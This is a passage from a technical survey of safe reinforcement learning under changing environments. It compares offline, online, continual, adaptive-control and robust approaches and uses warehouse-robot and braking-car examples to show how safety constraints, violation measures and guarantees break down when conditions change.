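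All these tests run the finished policy in the simulator that produced its log. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that measuring a policy's true value usually requires interacting with the environment, which the offline setting forbids. A shipping company would therefore have to use its policy to learn how safe it is.

### From offline to online

Offline-to-online safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on logged data and then improves it with data the agent collects itself. According to the textbook, an agent that collects new data must meet the same safety requirements as any other online agent.

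*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows that simply continuing to train an offline policy online can make it worse. In BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, the offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 100 rounds of further training, each with three episodes, the reward had fallen to 55 and the cost to 0. The agent kept to familiar actions because offline training had raised the estimated cost of unfamiliar ones, and most of the logged actions had zero cost. The Lagrange multiplier from offline training was also unsuitable for online training. One offline method arrived at about 1,500 for this task, while online training needed about 0.65.

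Marvel, a method from Chen and colleagues, first recalculates the estimates from the same log without the extra penalty on unfamiliar actions. During online training, it sets the multiplier according to how far cost is above the limit, how much excess has built up and how fast cost is rising. After 100 rounds, Marvel reached a reward of 580 at a cost of 19, while an agent that learned from scratch had a reward of 171 and a cost of 89. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost can spike early in fine-tuning, so an agent that is safe after 100 rounds may have been unsafe earlier. Some of the policies were also unsafe before online training began. In CarRun, another task with a limit of 20, the offline policy had a cost of 72.

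In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies on a real robot arm that pushed objects and kicked a ball. They first trained a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a separate policy to recover from risky situations. People deliberately steered the arm into failures to provide examples. During online training, the recovery policy took over whenever the model predicted a failure. Over 50 training episodes per task, this cut failures by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with fine-tuning alone. In simulation the average cut was 43.6 per cent, which left about 880 to 3,390 episodes with a failure per million steps, depending on the task.

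### When the environment changes after deployment

Li and colleagues freeze both the failure model and the recovery policy before online training starts, because failures are too rare to train either one further. Both would go out of date if the arm's motors wore down or the objects became heavier.

Offline policies have the same weakness. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual formulation assumes that the policy will be deployed in the environment that produced the log, and that benchmarks rarely test whether a policy can improve afterwards. If the packing area becomes crowded 90 per cent of the time instead of half, the BCRL robot still estimates the route's cost at 1.5 near misses, although the lowest possible average is now 2.7, and its budget formula permits an average of up to 3.2. Penalties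 for unfamiliar actions do not help, because the log contains so many trips along this route that taking it counts as familiar, even though its results have changed.

Offline methods cope better with a change that someone announces. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training several policies in advance and switching between them when the cost threshold changes. BCRL needs only one policy for this, because a new threshold only changes the starting budget. Offline methods can also handle some changes in what the agent observes. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes training agents on data from a stationary period, then forecasting how far off their observations will be during use and correcting for it. This helps when a sensor drifts, but not when a floor becomes slippery.

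Ni and colleagues propose that offline training should prepare an agent to keep learning, by giving it a memory of recent events and leaving it free to try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. They argue that a policy that almost never tries such actions may never rediscover the good ones. The opposing view is that caution should come first, because estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable and mistakes can be serious. Ni and colleagues accept some caution and argue that an adaptive agent can still avoid risk. But the score they suggest for testing such agents adds up reward over several episodes and leaves out cost, so an agent that recovers quickly from a collision could score higher than one that never collides.

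### Safe online reinforcement learning

Safe online reinforcement learning starts without logged data, and whether its agents can do harm while they learn depends on the method's safety guarantee. Stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge. *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* (2020) notes that safe methods with robust guarantees for nonlinear systems require a controller that already keeps the system stable.

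The main difference from COSRL is the assumption that the environment is fixed. Tomashevskiy says that methods that assume this may tolerate some change, but that it is unclear to what extent their original constraints will hold during and after a shift.

The assumption that the environment is fixed also affects what counts as success. In a fixed environment, the average excess of violations falls over time because the robot only has to learn once. If the warehouse robot causes 30 more near misses than its limit allows while it learns, the excess averages 0.3 per shift over 100 shifts and 0.003 over 10,000. If the warehouse changes every 100 shifts and each change causes another 30, the average stays at 0.3 for as long as the robot works.

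### Continual reinforcement learning

Continual reinforcement learning studies how an agent in a changing environment can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Coursey and colleagues describe this as a balance between stability (a network's ability to retain what it has learned) and plasticity (its ability to learn something new).

Elastic weight consolidation, a common method, favours stability by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. As a simplified example, suppose the robot has a single weight b, the distance in metres at which it starts to brake. It learned on a dry floor, where 1 metre is right, and now works on a wet floor, where it needs 2. The method would minimise

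(b − 2)² + k(b − 1)²,

where the first term is the error on the wet floor and k is the strength of the penalty. The answer is b = (2 + k)/(1 + k). With k = 0, the robot brakes at 2 metres and has forgotten the dry floor. With k = 9, it brakes at 1.1 metres and has hardly learned about the wet one. With k = 1 it brakes at 1.5 metres, a moderate error in both conditions by this measure, but on the wet floor the robot runs into whatever it was braking for.

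A robot that can detect water could learn both distances, if its network has enough capacity. Other methods store old experience and train on it alongside new experience, or add new parts to the network for new tasks.

Researchers usually judge continual agents by reward, forgetting and transfer, which is how much earlier learning helps with later tasks. Unless the reward penalizes collisions, a robot that hits shelves for a week after every change can do well on all three if it then recovers and remembers what it learned. Tests of safe continual methods have also had gaps. According to Coursey and colleagues, the first such method was tested on simple tasks, and forgetting and transfer were not measured.

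### Adaptive control

In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings while the system runs. It uses live measurements, and it succeeds if the system remains stable and follows its target. Engineers were controlling changing systems this way long before reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) covers seven decades of the work. Coursey and colleagues credit the field with provably optimal control in changing environments and mention its use in quadrotors and additive manufacturing.

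A small example shows how a controller can guarantee stability without knowing the system's parameters. Suppose a self-balancing robot's lean x, in degrees, follows

dx/dt = ax + u,

where a is the unknown rate at which it tips over and u is the motor's correction. The controller sets u = −kx and increases k at the rate x². While k is less than a, the lean grows, but so does k. Once k exceeds a, the lean shrinks towards zero. This works for any constant a, and if a later jumps to a higher value, k rises again until it is large enough.

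If a = 3, k starts at 0 and the robot starts with a 1-degree lean, the lean grows to about 3.2 degrees before it shrinks. The robot is mathematically stable, but it would break a 2-degree safety limit. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that classical adaptive control mainly gave asymptotic guarantees, which cover long-run behaviour, and that later methods improved behaviour in the meantime. *Physical AI* (2026) treats stability, robustness, adaptation and safety as separate properties, each needing its own argument.

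In the same example, k ends up at about 6.2, not 3, so the controller succeeds without ever finding the true value of a. Many adaptive controllers work this way. Accurate estimates usually require persistent excitation, meaning the system must move in varied enough ways for the data to reveal every unknown parameter. The same difficulty affects learning agents. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes to a component that leave the deployed policy's behaviour unchanged. For example, a robot that never reverses will not detect that its reverse gear has broken unless it tests the gear on purpose.

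The guarantees depend on assumptions about the system. The balancing controller works only if the equation has the right form and the motor pushes in the expected direction. A steady wind would keep the lean from reaching zero, so k would keep rising until delays in a real motor made the robot unstable. *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* reports that traditional schemes can become unstable and that improved versions rely on known bounds on the parameters and disturbances. Model-free adaptive control needs no accurate model, and engineers have used it to fly fixed-wing drones in wind.

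Coursey and colleagues object that even the model-free methods have no memory mechanism, so they typically have to relearn conditions that recur. This fairly describes most adaptive controllers, with two exceptions. Gain scheduling switches between controllers that engineers computed in advance, which serves as a memory for the conditions the engineers foresaw. Some newer schemes also use earlier measurements to correct their estimates, as *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) explains, but old measurements help only while they still describe the system.

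### Robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning avoids adaptation. The designer specifies a range of possible environments and trains one policy to work acceptably in all of them, usually by maximising worst-case reward. The policy then stays fixed, so there is no adjustment period in which it might do harm.

Designing for a range of conditions reduces reward. The warehouse robot could stay within its limit of 2 near misses by using the fast route a third of the time, for an average of 7.33 parcels a shift. Suppose the designer also wants it to be safe in busy months, when the fast route causes 10 near misses instead of 4. A single policy can then use the fast route only a ninth of the time, and it averages 6.44 parcels even when the warehouse is quiet. If the fast route ever causes 16 near misses, which is outside the range the designer specified, this policy averages about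 2.7 near misses and breaks the limit.

According to *Physical AI*, a more detailed model of the uncertainty makes a controller less conservative but requires the engineer to know more about the system. In some cases no robust policy exists, as with the forklifts that use a different aisle in each task.

### The approaches compared

The table gives the typical case for each approach, and individual methods differ.

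| Approach | Source of data | Harm while learning | Environment may change | Success | Assumed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline safe RL | Fixed log | None | No | High reward, average cost within the limit | A log that covers the relevant situations |
| Offline-to-online safe RL | Log, then own experience | Possible once online | Usually not | Fast improvement within the limit | A log and a usable starting policy |
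| Safe online RL | Own experience | Depends on the guarantee | No | Near-best reward, little violation | Costs and threshold; sometimes a safe starting policy |
| Continual RL | Own experience | Possible, usually not scored | Yes | Reward, little forgetting, transfer | Sometimes the changepoints |
| Adaptive control | Live measurements | Possible before the system settles | Yes, in an assumed form | Stability, following a target | Usually the model's structure, often bounds |
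| Robust RL | Usually a simulator or model | None after deployment, as the policy is fixed | Within a set range | Good results in the worst case | The range of environments |
| COSRL | Own experience | Must stay within the constraints | Yes | High reward within the constraints, including during adaptation | Varies; often little about future changes |

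## What can change in an environment, and how change is modelled

No agent can learn to cope with every kind of change. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily changing environment gives no consistent signal to learn from. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), no single continual learning algorithm is likely to do well in all environments either. A safety guarantee for a changing environment therefore has to specify what may change and how.

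### What changes

Tomashevskiy defines non-stationarity as a change in the distribution of at least one component of the MDP from one task to the next. A constrained MDP also has costs and a threshold, which can change.

| What changes | Case in the warehouse | Part of the CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A leaking roof wets the floor, and the robot takes twice as far to stop | Transition probabilities P |
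| Rewards | The company starts to pay double for delivering medicines | Reward function r |
| Costs | The safety officer starts to count passing within 1 metre of a worker as a near miss, instead of half a metre | Cost function c |
| Threshold | Managers cut the limit from 2 near misses a shift to 1 | Threshold d |
| Available actions | A lift breaks down, so the robot can no longer go upstairs | Set of actions |

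Some of these changes are more dangerous than others. New rewards do not change the cost of any policy, so a policy that met the constraint still does. New dynamics or a new cost function can make an unchanged policy unsafe. A new threshold does not invalidate what the robot has learned about the warehouse, but it can rule out what the robot was doing. With a limit of 2, the robot could take the fast route a third of the time, but with a limit of 1 it can only take the slow route, which has a cost of exactly 1. Neither route nor any mixture of the two has a cost below the new limit, so strict feasibility fails.

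In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2023) let the dynamics, rewards, constraint function and threshold all change from one episode to the next. Their examples include cars in changing weather and traffic, automated medical care for people whose behaviour changes, and energy systems that must balance supply with changing demand. They assume the agent knows the threshold for each episode, so it has to discover only the other changes.

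The effect of an action can also change while its name stays the same. If a technician reconnects the robot's motors the wrong way round, the command "left" turns it right. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of change because it makes records of past actions misleading. In a CMDP, this change alters the transition probabilities but not the set of actions.

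Whether a change counts as one in transition probabilities or in costs depends partly on how designers describe the state. Suppose seasonal staff fill the packing area. If the state includes the workers' positions, their arrival changes the transition probabilities, because someone is more likely to step in front of the robot, but the cost of nearly hitting a person stays the same. If the state leaves the workers out, their arrival appears as a higher expected cost for driving through the area.

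### What causes the change

Khetarpal and colleagues also classify change by what drives it. Passive change happens regardless of what the agent does. For example, frost in the loading bay alters the transition probabilities there, and it forms whether or not the robot moves.

Active change results from the agent's own actions. If the robot's wheels polish the floor along its usual route, its stopping distance there grows with every trip. This also alters the transition probabilities, but a different policy would have prevented it. Active change makes testing less reliable, because a route that was safe in a hundred test runs can become dangerous through use. Designers can sometimes deal with this by adding the floor's condition to the state. The model then treats wear as an effect of driving, and the agent can take it into account when it chooses a route.

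Hybrid change has both causes. Near misses on the fast route might rise partly because new staff arrive and partly because the regular staff get used to the robot and stop stepping aside. If the state does not describe the staff, both effects raise the route's expected cost.

### The pattern of change

Abrupt change happens between one time step and the next, as when a burst pipe floods an aisle. Gradual change happens in small increments, as when worn brakes add a few millimetres a day to the robot's stopping distance. Both examples alter the transition probabilities.

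Recurring change brings back earlier conditions. Khetarpal and colleagues describe an agent that drives a taxi through the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening rush. Demand alters its rewards and traffic alters its transition probabilities, but each condition returns the next day. To avoid forgetting the other conditions while it learns from the current one, the agent could give each condition the weight it expects that condition to have in the future.

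Predictable change follows a rule that the agent knows or can learn. For example, the warehouse might allow 2 near misses on day shifts and none on night shifts, so the threshold changes on a timetable. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) recommends treating predictable differences, such as those between night and day, as part of the context. The agent then has one fixed problem in which the time of day is an input.

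These patterns can overlap. A rush hour, for example, recurs, can start suddenly and is mostly predictable. How an agent should use its memory depends on the pattern. After an abrupt change, it should stop relying on old experience, but it will need that experience again if conditions recur. Run and Ding study agents that adapt through a record of recent events while their weights stay fixed. They note that an agent that uses only recent experience can do very well under one-way drift, while an agent that keeps everything can do well when conditions recur. They recommend testing any memory mechanism on one case where the agent should discard old experience and one where it should recover it.

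### A known number of hidden modes

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, start from the example of lifts in an office building, which have a morning rush, an evening rush and quieter periods. Their hidden-mode MDP consists of a small number of ordinary MDPs, called modes, which share the same states and actions but can have different transition probabilities and rewards. The environment is always in exactly one mode, which the agent cannot observe. At each step, the environment moves from mode m to mode n with a fixed probability, whatever the agent does. The agent knows in advance how many modes there are.

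The agent can therefore assume that every change leads to one of a few conditions, and that what it learns in one morning rush will be useful in the next. It also has relatively few probabilities to learn. With M modes, N states and K actions, there are N²MK + M² of them. Choi and colleagues tested the model on a simulated road where cars from two directions had to share one lane, with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions. This problem requires 393 probabilities, compared with 1,152 for a general model that treats every pair of mode and state as a separate hidden state. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) found that working out a policy directly from the hidden-mode model was also several orders of magnitude faster than working it out from the general one.

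The fixed number of modes can be a problem for safety. If designers allow for three modes and a fire drill creates a fourth, the agent has to treat the drill as whichever of the three fits best. It may then rely on what it has learned about that mode and expect corridors to be empty when they are full of people.

### A limit on the rate of change

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow conditions that the agent has never met but limit how fast they can arrive. For any two times t and t′, and for every state, action and next state, they require:

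- W₁(Pₜ, Pₜ′) ≤ L_p |t − t′|;
- |rₜ − rₜ′| ≤ L_r |t − t′|.

L_p and L_r are the maximum rates at which the transition probabilities and the rewards can change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The agent is assumed to have an accurate model of the present, called a snapshot, but not to know how the environment will evolve.

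Suppose the robot stops in exactly 1 metre today, and L_p is 0.05 metres per shift. Ten shifts from now, its average stopping distance can be at most 1.5 metres. The robot can plan for that distance without knowing whether the floor will get wetter or drier. A safe version of the model would also need a limit on how fast costs can change, which the original does not include.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested this kind of planning in a grid where an agent could cross either of two bridges to reach a reward, with holes beside the path. The right-hand bridge was shorter, and neither was slippery at the start, but either could become slippery. An agent that planned from the snapshot alone always went right. An agent that planned for the worst change allowed went left, because the left-hand bridge was less risky if conditions got worse. This cautious agent did better when the right-hand bridge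 became slippery and worse when the left-hand one did.

The rate limit is useful only if it is correct. L_p would have to be large to allow for a burst pipe, and the robot would then plan for a flood at every step.

### Hidden parameters that evolve

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, assume that change follows a rule that the agent can learn. Their model is the dynamic parameter MDP, in which a set of hidden numbers z determines the transition probabilities and rewards in each episode. These numbers might describe the weather for an outdoor robot, or the preferences of the person an assistive robot helps, which change the robot's rewards. Between episodes, z changes according to a fixed distribution p(z′ | z), so its next value depends on the present one. For example, a clear sky is unlikely to turn to rain a moment later.

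If the agent knew z, it could add z to the state and treat the problem as an ordinary MDP. Since it doesn't, it has to infer z from experience and learn how z changes. It can then prepare for the next episode before it begins. If the warehouse floor gets dustier every day until the cleaners come on Sunday, the robot can brake earlier on Saturday morning without skidding first.

Tomashevskiy regards the hidden-mode and bounded-rate models as reactive because, unlike this model, they do not actively predict how the environment will change between episodes. The hidden-mode model is closer to this one than that suggests, because its fixed switching probabilities also let the agent forecast the next mode. The larger difference is that z can take a continuous range of values, so the designer does not have to count the conditions in advance. This model still assumes that z stays constant within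 each episode, that the agent does not influence it, and that it always changes by the same rule.

### The variation budget

A variation budget limits only the total amount of change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses one for bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and has no changing state to track. The average rewards may change any number of times, gradually or in jumps, as long as the changes add up to no more than the budget.

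Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, extend the idea to constrained problems. They compare each episode k with the next, at every step h:

- B_r = Σₖ Σₕ max |rₖ,ₕ(s, a) − rₖ₊₁,ₕ(s, a)|
- B_c = Σₖ Σₕ max |cₖ,ₕ(s, a) − cₖ₊₁,ₕ(s, a)|
- B_p = Σₖ Σₕ max Σ_s′ |Pₖ,ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₖ₊₁,ₕ(s′ | s, a)|

Each maximum is over all states s and actions a. The total is B = B_r + B_c + B_p, and the variation budget is an upper limit on it. (Wei and colleagues require a benefit to stay above a threshold instead of a cost to stay below one, but the sum has the same form.) Many bounds on regret and constraint violation grow with B.

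Suppose the robot makes one trip per shift, so there is only one step to add up. Rewards and transition probabilities stay the same, and the only thing that changes is the expected number of near misses on a trip through the packing area. The threshold is 0.3 per trip. Here are two possible histories:

| Shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt jump | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
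| Slow drift | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The jump has one change of 0.4 and seven of zero, so B = 0.4. The drift has eight changes of 0.05, so B = 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 as well.

Suppose the robot learns the true value after each trip and takes the route again only if that value was within the threshold. In the drift, it makes one unsafe trip, in shift 6, and exceeds the threshold by 0.05. In the jump, it also makes one unsafe trip, in shift 5, but exceeds the threshold by 0.2.

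A safety margin of 0.05 keeps the robot safe during the drift. The robot takes the route only if the last value was at most 0.25, so it makes its last trip in shift 5, when the value is exactly 0.3. The same margin doesn't protect it from the jump, because the last value before the jump was 0.1. A jump of 0.4 would require a margin of 0.4, which is more than the threshold, so the robot could never use the route. The margin has to match the largest single change, but the budget limits only the sum of the changes. A rate limit of 0.05 per shift would have ruled out the jump.

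The total also leaves out where a change happens and in which direction. A route that becomes safer uses as much of the budget as one that becomes more dangerous, and a change of 0.4 in the pay for a parcel counts the same as a change of 0.4 in the risk to a worker. Neither Wei and colleagues' sum nor Ding and Lavaei's similar one counts changes to the threshold, although Run and Ding note that one could add terms for changes in the constraints.

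### Change without a limit

In the adversarial model, an opponent can choose new rewards at every step to harm the agent as much as possible. The agent cannot assume that anything it has learned will still be true at the next step. Researchers usually compare the agent with the single fixed action that would have done best in hindsight. Besbes and colleagues point out that this action may do far worse than choosing the best action at each step, so an agent that nearly matches it can still do badly.

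Safety constraints can become impossible to meet. In the earlier example with two aisles and a threshold of 1, if the forklifts always go to the aisle that the robot is more likely to choose, the robot meets them at least half the time and averages at least 2 near misses. No learning rule can bring that average below the threshold, even though one aisle is clear in every shift. The robot could stay safe only if it were allowed to remain parked.

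### When a hidden condition looks like change

An environment can look non-stationary because the agent does not see everything that matters. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that may leave out part of the true state.

Suppose the fast route causes 1 near miss when the packing area is empty and 7 when it is crowded, and the staff roster shows which it will be. For a robot that can read the roster, nothing about the route changes, because the cost is a fixed function of the state. If the area is crowded for months at a time, a robot that cannot read the roster sees the cost jump from 1 to 7. If the area is instead crowded on a random half of all days, the same robot sees a steady average of 4.

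In this last case, both robots could treat the warehouse as stationary, but the one with the roster can do better. It can take the fast route on empty days and the slow one on crowded days, averaging 8 parcels and 1 near miss. The robot without the roster still averages at most 7.33 parcels at its limit of 2 near misses.

Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP with changing transition probabilities and rewards can be rewritten as a POMDP with fixed ones, by making time a hidden part of the state. A floor that becomes slippery in December is then modelled by a fixed rule that the floor is slippery whenever the time is in December. This does not make learning easier by itself, because, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson note, the agent cannot explore time as it explores a building, since it passes through each moment only once. Whether an environment counts as changing can also depend on how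 other agents are modelled. If a second robot is learning in the same warehouse, transition probabilities and rewards change from the first robot's point of view, even if the rules that govern the two robots together stay the same.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the usual definition of change can classify the same problem as either changing or unchanging. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at each step. The second action's reward distribution changes about half the time if the hidden variable is the result of each draw, but never changes if the hidden variable is the probability of one half. The agent's experience is identical under both descriptions, but over 1,000 transitions between steps the variation total is about 500 under the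 first and 0 under the second.

Dynamic regret has the same problem. Someone who knew each draw in advance would earn 0.9 per step on average, while no agent without that knowledge can earn more than 0.8. Even the best possible agent therefore has an average dynamic regret of 0.1 per step, however long it runs. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy therefore propose a definition that depends only on what the agent can experience, so that two problems the agent cannot tell apart always get the same label.

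Safety also depends on when the agent can notice a change. Run and Ding distinguish changes that someone announces, changes that the agent can infer only after several interactions, and changes whose evidence arrives after a long delay. An agent that copes with announced changes may still be unable to detect changes by itself. In the hardest cases, the evidence comes after an early choice that the agent cannot reverse. For example, a robot that can detect a slippery floor only by braking has to brake on it at least once to find out that it is slippery.

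## Why change makes a safety guarantee harder to state

In a changing environment, a safety guarantee may not specify which conditions it covers, how long it lasts or which threshold applies. The difficulty differs for each type of guarantee.

### Forms of guarantee

The most common form of safety guarantee is the CMDP's limit on expected cumulative cost. In a fixed environment, engineers can check it by estimating next month's average cost from last month's runs. When conditions change, the expected cost of the same policy changes too. For example, a warehouse robot that takes the fast route a third of the time averages 2 near misses a shift in quiet months. In busy months, when the fast route causes 10 near misses a shift, the robot averages 4. Over a year with nine quiet months and three busy ones, it averages 2.5. If the limit is an average of 3, the policy meets it over the year but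 exceeds it during the three busy months.

The definition by Coursey and colleagues removes this ambiguity by judging each task by its own conditions and threshold. However, it covers only current and past tasks, so it doesn't guarantee safety on the next one. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues compare their learner with the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints on average over all episodes. They note that such a policy can earn arbitrarily more reward than one that satisfies them in every episode, so the period over which constraints are averaged also affects how much a "safe" agent should be able to earn.

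The threshold can be ambiguous too. Suppose managers lower it from 2 near misses per shift to 1 halfway through the year, and the robot averages 1.5 per shift in both halves. The robot meets the year's average threshold of 1.5 but exceeds the threshold that applies in the second half.

Another form, which Wachi and colleagues call a joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent enters any unsafe state during an episode. They show that keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below a given value also keeps this probability below that value. The reverse isn't true, because an episode with fifty unsafe steps counts the same toward the probability as an episode with one.

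A limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour needs a time span. If the risk is at most 1 per cent per shift and shifts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe shift in 100 is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In a changing environment, this calculation requires knowing the risks under conditions that haven't occurred yet. If the agent runs forever, any constant risk per shift, however small, makes an unsafe shift certain in the end. Its lifetime risk stays below about 1 per cent only if the risks of all its shifts add up to no more than about 1 per cent, for example 0.5 per cent in the first shift, 0.25 per cent in the next, and so on. Risk is hard to keep reducing in this way when the agent keeps meeting new hazards.

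The strictest form of safety guarantee requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every step with probability 1. In a fixed environment, a state and action that meet this limit once will always meet it, so the agent can build a list of safe ones. If the environment changes, the list may be wrong. Tomashevskiy points out that such a limit requires knowledge of safe states and actions that remains valid for the agent's whole life, which designers usually lack. Only two of the eleven methods in the survey's tables offer a guarantee for each state, and both guarantees hold only with high probability.

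Wachi and colleagues' list of formulations includes per-step thresholds that vary over time, such as a speed limit that changes during a drive. But someone has to supply those thresholds as part of the problem's specification. Wachi and colleagues also prove that limiting total cost is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to whatever remains of the budget, adjusted for discounting. Using a budget well therefore depends on what comes later. A robot that uses up its 2 near misses in a quiet morning has none left when temporary staff arrive in the afternoon.

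The word "hard" can refer to different forms of safety guarantee. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) lists three settings that researchers call hard, one of which allows violations in any episode as long as their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

That last kind of guarantee limits total violation over many episodes, and its meaning depends on how one adds up. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in episode k and dₖ the threshold. Net violation is Σ (Cₖ − dₖ). Positive violation is Σ max(0, Cₖ − dₖ), which counts only the episodes that exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and costs that alternate between 0 and 20, they give very different results:

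| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Cost minus threshold | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Positive part | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

After 100 episodes, net violation is still zero, but positive violation has reached 500. Stradi and colleagues explain why this offsetting is wrong for safety using the example of a self-driving car, which cannot "repair" an earlier crash by avoiding another collision.

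*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) traces such cancellation to the tendency of Lagrangian methods to oscillate around the best solution, so that only the average of their policies converges. The warehouse robot with the self-adjusting fine did this in its cycle of slow, slow, fast. Measured against its limit of 2, the three shifts count as −1, −1 and +2, so net violation is zero over each cycle, but positive violation keeps growing by 2 every three shifts.

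A changing environment creates more opportunities for cancellation. Suppose the threshold is again 10 and there is one episode a month. If nine easy months have a cost of 0 each and three icy months have a cost of 40 each, the net violation over the year is 9 × (−10) + 3 × 30 = 0, because the easy months offset the violations in the icy ones. Stradi and colleagues note that work on changing constraints by Ding and Lavaei and by Wei and colleagues uses measures that allow cancellation.

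*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the positive measure much more reasonable but also much harder to keep low. Müller and colleagues suggest that in practice one could use it only for constraints and let rewards cancel. Letting rewards cancel makes sense because a good day's deliveries make up for a bad day's.

A policy can cause far too many near misses on an occasional bad day and still have a positive violation of zero, because Cₖ is an average over possible outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) instead adds up the excess at every step the agent actually takes, so neither a safe step nor a lucky run can offset an unsafe step.

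A small total also doesn't show when the violations happen. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the total positive violation is at most the square root of the number of episodes. After 10,000 episodes the total is at most 100, so at most ten episodes can have exceeded the threshold by 10 or more, but all ten could have come right after the same change.

### How a constraint goes out of date

Counting violations correctly is of little use if the limit no longer fits the conditions. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 20 metres. If we ignore reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The highest safe speed is therefore √(2μg × 20).

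On a dry road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.7, a car can stop within 20 metres from about 16.6 m/s (60 km/h), and a designer might set this as the car's speed limit. On a slippery road with μ = 0.2, the right limit is 8.9 m/s. A car travelling at 16.6 m/s there needs 70 metres to stop. If something blocks the road 20 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 14 m/s, even though it never exceeded its speed limit. The goal is still to stop within 20 metres, but the original speed limit no longer achieves it.

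In the May paper, Tomashevskiy distinguishes this kind of failure, in which the agent obeys an outdated constraint, from one in which the agent gets the right constraint too late to act on it. The car can fail in both ways. Suppose it reaches the ice at 16.6 m/s and detects the new friction at once. Even if it brakes as hard as the surface allows, it needs about 3.9 seconds and 50 metres to slow to 8.9 m/s, and until then it cannot stop within 20 metres. A guarantee that it always can is therefore false unless the car slows down before it reaches the ice.

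An outdated constraint can also be too strict. A car that still drives at 8.9 m/s after the road has dried is safe but needlessly slow.

### Fixed and adjustable constraints

Tomashevskiy's survey sorts safety constraints into classes by which of their two parts, the cost function and the threshold, can change after deployment. The examples here apply these classes to the car.

| Class | What can change | Example |
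|---|---|---|
| Predefined | Neither part | Speed must not exceed 16.6 m/s |
| Partly adjustable | The function or the threshold, but not both | Speed must not exceed √(2μg × 20), with μ updated as the road changes |
| Adjustable | Both parts | Stopping distance at the current friction must not exceed the distance the car can see |

The adjustable constraint also accounts for fog. If friction is 0.2 and visibility is only 10 metres, the adjustable constraint allows 6.3 m/s, whereas the partly adjustable one still allows 8.9 m/s.

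Adjustments to a safety constraint can be data-driven or time-dependent. A car that sets its speed limit using friction estimated from its wheels has a data-driven constraint, while one that follows a lower speed limit from November to March has a time-dependent one. The time-dependent constraint works without sensors, but it doesn't account for ice in October.

Whether a constraint is predefined or adjustable depends partly on how the designer describes the problem. If friction is part of the state, "v²/(2μg) must not exceed 20" is a predefined constraint, because neither the formula nor the number changes. A designer who foresees that friction matters can therefore write one rule for all roads. Adjustable constraints are for conditions that the designer could not describe as fully in advance.

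According to the survey, adjustable constraints are the most popular kind in safe online learning, but tests do not always require them. Coursey and colleagues' simulated running robot has a speed limit of 3.2096 m/s whether or not it has lost a leg, although their definition allows each task its own threshold.

### Adaptation time as a safety constraint

An adjustable constraint gives no protection until the agent adapts its behaviour to it. A car travelling at 16.6 m/s that takes five seconds to detect ice covers 83 metres under the old limit. Tomashevskiy's definition of the problem therefore includes a maximum adaptation time. The survey found no earlier work that treated the speed of adjustment as a safety constraint.

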